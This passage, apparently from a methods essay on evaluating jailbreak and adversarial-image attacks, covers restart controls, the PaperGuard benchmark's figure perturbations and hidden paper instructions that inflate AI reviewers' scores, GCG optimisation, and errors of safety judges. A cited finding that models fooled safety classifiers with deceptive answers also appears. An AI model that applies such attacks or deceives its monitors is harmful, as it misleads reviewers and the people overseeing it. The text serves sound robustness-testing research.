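The right control for a union of three objectives is three restarts of the best single objective, because both give the attacker three attempts at each case. Without that control, the union of 80% is not evidence that using different objectives helped. Three runs of B from different random starting points would probably also break different cases. If they broke cases 3 to 7, 2 to 6 and 4 to 8, their union would be 70%, so 20 of the 30 points gained over a single run of B would come from the extra attempts.

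The restarts should use the same total computation as the union. If A and B each use one unit of computation and C uses four, the fair control is six runs of B. The same judge should score every run, since each extra attempt adds false alarms, whether it repeats one objective or uses a different one.

### The attacks in PaperGuard

PaperGuard, a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, uses several image attacks, with AutoAttack cited as the precedent. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) used PGD, APGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack to alter figures in 120 papers so that three VLMs would give higher scores. Each review rates eight aspects of a paper from 1 to 10, and the table gives the average rise in the sum of these ratings.

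| Model | PGD | APGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 11.1 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 12.8 | 14.1 | 9.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 12.6 | 14.0 | 9.2 |

These are averages for each attack, not the worst case. To get the worst case, an evaluator would take each paper's largest rise across the attacks and average those rises. If PGD adds 4 and 20 points to two papers and APGD adds 18 and 8, the attacks' averages are 12 and 13, but the worst-case average is 19.

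The table also can't show which objective is best, because the attacks also differ in other ways. PGD and APGD choose their step size differently. The Carlini-Wagner attack limits the Euclidean length of the change instead of the largest change to a pixel. Once the overall rating has risen by a set margin, such as one point, its objective stops rewarding further increases and only makes the change to the figure smaller. We would therefore expect a smaller rise from this objective, even if the attack works well.

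With PGD, figures optimized against one of these models raised a second model's scores by 81% to 98% as much as figures optimized against the second model directly. This is surprising, since image jailbreaks rarely transfer between models. Inflated scores may transfer more easily than harmful answers, or almost any disturbance to a figure may raise the scores. Testing figures with random noise of the same size as the PGD perturbations would help tell these explanations apart.

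PaperGuard also reports a low ASR that may reflect badly formatted output rather than robustness. When Zhao and colleagues hid instructions in the text of papers, the attack had its lowest ASR, 46%, on a small DeepSeek model. But only about 62% of that model's reviews were in a usable format. If the unusable reviews counted as failed attacks, the ASR among usable reviews was about 74%, close to the rates for the other models.

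### Signs of a broken evaluation

The ASR should not fall when the perturbation budget grows. A small drop can be chance, but a larger one may mean that the step size no longer suits the budget, or that the attack has used the larger budget to lower the loss without making the intended behaviour more likely. The evaluator can correct the score by counting every success at 4/255 as a success at 8/255 too.

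More steps should also help, provided that the evaluator keeps every success found along the way. If the evaluator tests only the last image, the ASR may fall as steps are added. In the sampling study, Beyer and colleagues tested the prompts from each step separately. Of five text attacks, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved on their first prompt. One of the others starts from hand-written templates that already worked very well on two of the models, which left little room for improvement. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the optimiser does nothing or that the attack started near its maximum success rate.

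With a very large budget, an attack should nearly always succeed if it only has to fool an image classifier or make a caption wrong, since the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, used this expectation to question the low ASR of an unconstrained attack, and their retest reached 100%. They also warn that the expectation might not carry over directly to language models. It needn't hold for jailbreaks of a VLM, because a model could refuse every harmful request whatever the image. A low ASR with no limit on the image is a good reason to inspect the attack, but it doesn't prove that the attack is flawed.

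If the loss falls and the ASR stays flat, the objective is the first thing to check, but the loss may also not have fallen far enough. When a target-prefix loss drops from 20 to 5, for example, the target text still has a probability of less than 1%. The evaluator can test for this by prefilling the target. If harmful answers remain rare, reaching the target doesn't produce the behaviour, and more optimisation towards it will probably not help. If they become common, the optimiser probably needs more time. A judge that misses real successes can also keep the measured ASR flat, so somebody should read a sample of the responses.

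During GCG attacks on Llama 3.1, refusals became rarer, but the answers that replaced them were no more likely to be seriously harmful. Beyer and colleagues expected this from the affirmative objective, which does not reward harm after the opening of the response. But they found very similar curves with REINFORCE, which does reward later harm, and could not explain why. A better objective may therefore not remove the pattern.

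If the loss hardly changes, the cause may be a programming error. In one test on Llama 2, mishandling an invisible space token in the target text reduced GCG's success rate by 28%. Comparing the target with the model's own output token by token would reveal this mistake.

### Separate judges for the search and the score

A judge that guides the search should not also score the final responses. Suppose the search tries 100 images for one request, none produces a harmful response, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses. The judge then has a 63% chance of flagging at least one response, and the search will keep the image that produced it. If the same judge scores the final response, it will probably repeat its mistake.

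A second judge with the same error rate but unrelated errors would reduce these false successes from 63% to less than 1%. If it shared 30% of the first judge's mistakes, they would fall only to 19%. An evaluator should therefore choose a final judge that was trained differently from the first, not just one with a different name. This also applies when the first judge is used only to select which image to keep and is not part of the loss.

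In a position paper, Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench judge with StrongREJECT on 5.27 million responses. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and by up to 24% across models. These differences are large enough to reverse many comparisons between objectives, though they don't show which judge is right.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's output increased by up to 0.24 the share of harmful responses that a judge missed. If half of all responses were harmful, that would lower the measured ASR by 12 points. Deliberate changes to the output made some judges classify every harmful response as safe. Judges can also label harmless responses as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work from 2025 in which models fooled safety classifiers with deceptive answers that only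 sounded harmful.

To estimate a judge's errors, people have to label some responses that it flagged and some that it passed. If the judge reports an ASR of $A$, a share $u$ of the flagged responses are real successes, and a share $v$ of the passed ones are too, the corrected figure is

$$A\,u + (1-A)\,v$$

With $A = 0.4$, $u = 0.6$ and $v = 0.05$, this gives 27% instead of 40%. The labels should cover each objective and model separately, and labellers should not know which objective produced a response.

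Schwinn and Geisler checked for both kinds of error. They found one false positive in a random sample of 20 responses, and three real successes among 20 responses that the judge had counted as failures. They concluded that their ASR was probably not too high. But three out of 20 is a small sample, and the true share of successes among the responses counted as failures could be between 3% and 38%. The position paper recommends checking 100 responses for every new attack or defence. If 15 of those 100 were real successes, the range would narrow to between 9% and 24%.

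### What a robustness claim should state

A reader can interpret an ASR only with the following information:

- the behaviour that counts as a success, and the rate at which it occurs without an attack
- the attacker's access to the model and knowledge of the defence
- the perturbation budget
- the objectives, including any target texts, and the ASR for each as well as for their union
- the steps, restarts, sampled responses and total computation
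- the judge and its estimated errors
- the number of test cases and a confidence interval
- how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything is robust to jailbreaks but useless

A claim with invented numbers might read: "With access to the weights, full knowledge of the defence and a perturbation budget of 8/255, attacks using our three objectives succeeded on 32 of 100 requests (95% interval 23% to 42%). We ran each objective from five starting points, sampled 20 responses per image and confirmed every success by hand. Two requests succeeded without an attack." The interval accounts for chance in which requests were tested, but not for attacks that nobody tried. Even with zero successes in 100 requests, the 95% interval for the true success rate of the same attacks would extend to 3.6%.

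Thorough tests take a lot of compute. GCG with its usual settings needs 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request, and running three objectives with five restarts each would multiply that by 15. The position paper acknowledges that small test sets let researchers without large budgets try more ideas, and that 50 requests are enough to detect a very large effect. It also notes that machine learning has advanced quickly in other areas despite flawed measurements. But it argues that small, improvised test sets force later researchers to rerun everything to make a comparison. It suggests using a small fixed set of requests during development and the full set for headline claims.

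Limited compute is a weaker reason to test only a few objectives when image attacks use a fixed target text, because 500 steps of PGD need only 500 forward and 500 backward passes. Evaluators can also run the attack that needs the least compute first, and run the more demanding ones only on cases that no earlier attack has broken. If the first attack breaks 70 of 100 cases, this saves 70% of the later work. This procedure gives the share of cases broken by at least one attack but not a separate ASR for each objective, so it suits a test of robustness better than a comparison of objectives.

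Stronger tests take more resources, but they are needed mainly to support a claim that a model is robust, because a single successful attack that takes few resources is enough to show that a model is vulnerable. A developer without the resources for stronger tests can still publish the success rates of the attacks it ran, without presenting them as an upper limit.
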